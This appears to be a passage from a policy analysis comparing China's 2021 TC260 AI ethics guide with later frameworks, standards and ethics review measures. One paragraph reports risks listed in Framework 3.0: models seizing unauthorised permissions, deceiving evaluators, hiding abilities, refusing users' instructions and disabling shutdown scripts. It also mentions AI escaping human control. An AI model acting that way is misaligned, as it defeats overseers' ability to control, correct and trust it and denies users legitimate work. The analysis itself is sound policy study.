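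The names of the guide's five risks are also missing. The basic requirements cover human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Only ethical literacy lacks a close counterpart in the 2019 principles, and it has none among the guide's risks either.

The division by activity looks more like TC260's, but the categories differ. "Management" includes making policy, setting standards and supervising, so the norms apply to officials as well as companies. "Use" includes procurement, and "supply" includes running a service. The city bank in the loan example would be a user when buying the system and a supplier when running it for customers, whereas TC260 would treat it as a deployer.

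A few of the norms' specific requirements are closer to the guide. Suppliers should state what an AI product can and cannot do, give people a simple way to leave an AI mode, and prepare for emergencies. Freshfields found similar recommendations in the guide, and the 2019 principles are less detailed on these points. The expert committee may have taken these requirements from the guide, but they are also obvious things to ask of a supplier.

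### TC260's safety frameworks

TC260 mostly did not reuse the guide's categories when it issued version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It wrote in the introduction that the framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced in October 2023. The framework separated risks inherent in models, data and systems from risks in their application. Ethics became one of four areas of application risk, covering discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, and the possibility of AI one day escaping human control.

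Version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2025) added a third group of risks, called "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three groups. Its preface names versions 1.0 and 2.0 as its basis, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the same history. Neither traces the series back to the 2021 guide. All three versions are advisory.

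The 2021 guide defined loss of control broadly enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. Version 3.0 is much more specific. Under "behaviour deviating from expectations", it describes models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also mentions reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task.

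The other 2021 concerns still appear, but they are spread across different categories. Version 3.0 puts discrimination under algorithms, for instance, and unclear responsibility under the interaction of people and robots. It sorts risks mainly by where they arise, which avoids some of the overlap in the 2021 list. TC260 also added principles for grading risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, which gives companies some help deciding what to fix first.

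TC260 divided the advice at the end of version 3.0 among people who develop models, build and deploy applications, operate them, and use them. The guide has much the same stages, but they are also the ordinary stages of a software product.

### A slide deck and a citation

TC260's five risk names reappear, in a different order, in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a slide deck from CCID, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The deck lists the "five major ethical risks" of AI as infringement, discrimination, social, responsibility and loss-of-control risk. A copy dated April 2025 circulates through the financial portal Eastmoney.

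CCID's researchers almost certainly took the categories from TC260, either directly or through another author. TC260 had tied social risk to misuse and abuse, and CCID's researchers added the technology's own limitations as a cause. The deck is not binding, but it shows that a government research institute was still using the categories four years after the guide.

TC260 also cited the 2021 guide explicitly in the notes to the draft practice guide it published in January 2026. A self-citation in a draft of an equally non-binding text is weaker evidence of wide influence than a citation from another body would be, but it shows that TC260 still considered the guide current after five years.

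### The generative AI standard and the ethics review measures

GB/T 45654-2025 contains security requirements for services that generate text, images and other content. TC260 first issued them as a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and they became a voluntary national standard in April 2025. An appendix sorts 31 risks into five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values";
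- discriminatory content;
- commercial violations, such as breaches of trade secrets;
- infringement of other people's rights;
- failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information.

The standard's groups for discrimination and infringement match two of the guide's headings, but it has no separate group for loss of control or unclear responsibility. The groups more likely come from the interim measures on generative AI that seven agencies issued in July 2023, which the standard helps companies follow. The standard also sets numerical thresholds, while Freshfields' account of the guide includes none. For example, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

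The trial measures on AI ethics review, which ten departments issued in April 2026, are binding. In Chinese they are called 办法 ("measures"), a common name for administrative rules, although the English title of Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) makes them sound advisory. MIIT's draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up ethics review committees or outsource the work. According to CSET, which translated the draft, the committees had to confirm that the technology did not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

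According to Xinhua, the final measures direct reviewers' attention to human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness. These are three of the six basic requirements in the 2021 Ethical Norms, under almost the same names, which suggests that the wording came from the expert committee rather than TC260. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert, as calling the measures an extension and refinement of China's institutional framework for the ethics of science and technology. That framework developed largely through the science ministry, which led general measures on ethics review in 2023.

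One item in the measures is closer to the guide. Reviewers must consider how developers selected their training data, and TC260 had recommended in 2021 that developers keep a record of this. A company that followed the advice would already have had records to give its review committee. But the drafters of the measures could easily have thought of this item without the guide.

### The ethics guidelines of May 2026

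TC260 addressed the subject of the 2021 guide again in its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that the committee published a draft on 17 April 2026 and took comments until 26 April. TC260 issued the final text on 19 May.

The guidelines are advisory too. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes them as a reference text that creates no new rules and is meant especially to help small and medium-sized companies.

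In the table below, the 2021 column combines the five types in TC260's draft with the summaries by SESEC and Freshfields. The 2026 column follows TC260's short interpretation, available in English in SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). The names of the 2026 drafters come from the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing.

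| | 2021 guide | 2026 ethics guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Developers, designers and manufacturers, deployers; a separate heading on customer use | Application developers, service providers, users |
| Risks or impacts | Loss of control; social; infringement; discrimination; responsibility | Human dominance; public order; individual perceptions and social values; polarisation and discrimination; life, health and fundamental rights; ecology |
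| Principles | Basic requirements, including agile governance | Human well-being; right to life; fairness; risk management; transparency; privacy and security; control and trustworthiness; agile co-governance; shared benefits |
| Fields needing special care | Public services, finance, health, welfare, education | Life and health, social governance, information and news, knowledge production, finance |
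| Duties of developers and manufacturers | Record key decisions, trace risks, build fail-safes, explain limits | Look beyond performance metrics, use extreme caution, keep AI transparent, controllable and traceable |
| Duties of deployers or service providers | Avoid AI as the sole basis for decisions in the five fields, offer alternatives, take complaints | Guarantee a right to opt out, minimise data, prepare emergency intervention |
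| Duties of users | None in Freshfields' list | Use AI rationally, obey the law, protect themselves |
| Drafters | SESEC and Freshfields name none | Tsinghua University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and others |

Four of the five 2021 risks have a rough counterpart among the six impacts. The exception is responsibility risk, although TC260 asks developers for traceability. According to the World Internet Conference, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, also listed responsibility for decisions among the problems AI had made more prominent.

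Replacing "loss of control" with "human dominance" changed what counts as a risk. In 2021 the test was whether the makers and deployers controlled the system. A tutoring app that works as its maker planned would pass, even if students let it make every decision for them. The 2026 document calls for people to keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so such an app would now be a concern.

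The clearest later addition is advice on emotional dependence, which urges people to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not to let it replace real relationships. TC260's 2019 white paper had raised a similar concern about companion robots, but the 2021 guide's definition of social risk barely covered it.

The drafters also warned of "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing tastes, and of declining mental abilities. The conference's shorter report adds that they encouraged open access to models, tools and evaluation benchmarks. Ecological stress is a new heading and was added late. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026) lists five risks and six principles in the April draft, none of them about ecology. The draft also included a rule that developers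 should not build AI mainly to replace human workers. TC260's interpretation of the final text does not mention that rule, but the interpretation is brief, so the final text may still contain it.

The list of fields has changed with the technology. It no longer has separate entries for welfare and education, and it now includes news and knowledge production, where generative AI has had obvious effects. The right to opt out resembles the 2021 advice to offer alternatives that don't use AI, but it may give people less, since someone could refuse to let a bank's AI assess them and still have no other way to apply for a loan.

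SESEC reports that the guidelines put national interest and social order before individual well-being. That order is hard to see in TC260's interpretation, whose list of principles begins with human well-being and the right to life. A company whose product served one aim at the expense of the other would get different advice from the two accounts.

TC260's interpretation does not mention the 2021 guide or state that the new text replaces it. LexisNexis notes that the draft had a normative references section, where a formal citation would belong, but published summaries do not list its contents. The code TC260-005 puts the guidelines in the same series as TC260-003 rather than the practice guide series, although SESEC calls them a "practice guideline". The two texts therefore appear to coexist, and the 2026 text is the better starting point for a company because it is more recent and covers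 chatbots and other generative AI.

### Early judgements and later events

Freshfields thought in January 2021 that the guide might become law, as the personal information specification had. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021, resembles part of the guide. It lets people refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a company made it by automated means alone. The draft law of October 2020 already contained a version of this right, a month before TC260 published a draft of its guide, so the legislators cannot have taken the idea from the guide. TC260 may have taken it from them.

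Two later sets of binding rules on facial recognition are also close to TC260's advice to offer alternatives. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court instructed courts to support residents who wanted a way into their housing estate other than facial recognition. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the police ministry barred organisations from making facial recognition the only means of verification where another method would serve the same purpose. However, the court based its rules on the Civil Code and other statutes, and the 2025 measures cover only one technology.

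There is no sign that the 2021 guide went from technical document to national standard, as TC260-003 did in fourteen months. Freshfields was right that Chinese rules often develop this way.

There is no public evidence that a company, court or regulator has relied on the guide. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, said in 2026 that his company had set up an ethics committee for its large language models from the outset, but the World Internet Conference's report doesn't link the committee to TC260's advice. An engineer may still have used the guide as a checklist without telling anyone, and a judge with a statute to apply would have no reason to cite it.

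Jia Kai and Xue Lan, two Chinese scholars of public policy, called the guide an interim result of China's work on AI governance. Xue chairs the expert committee that wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms, so he was describing a process he had helped lead. Their judgement has held up, since new texts keep appearing. In July 2026 the industry ministry helped launch an international action plan on AI ethics. Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026) describes the plan in familiar terms, including agile governance, the correction of bias and clear boundaries of responsibility. On 1 December Xinhua reported new ethics guidance on the development of intelligent robots, a narrower subject than that of the 2021 guide.

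MERICS, a German institute that studies China, was more critical in June 2021, when it saw a wide gap between Chinese AI principles and practice and considered state surveillance at odds with the principles. The gap has since narrowed for companies, at least on paper, because they now face binding rules on automated decisions, generative AI and ethics review. Less has changed for the state. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to government bodies, but it also allows cameras in public places to collect images needed for public security without each person's consent. People in China now have some legal grounds to refuse a face scan at a bank, but very few to refuse one by a police camera on the street.
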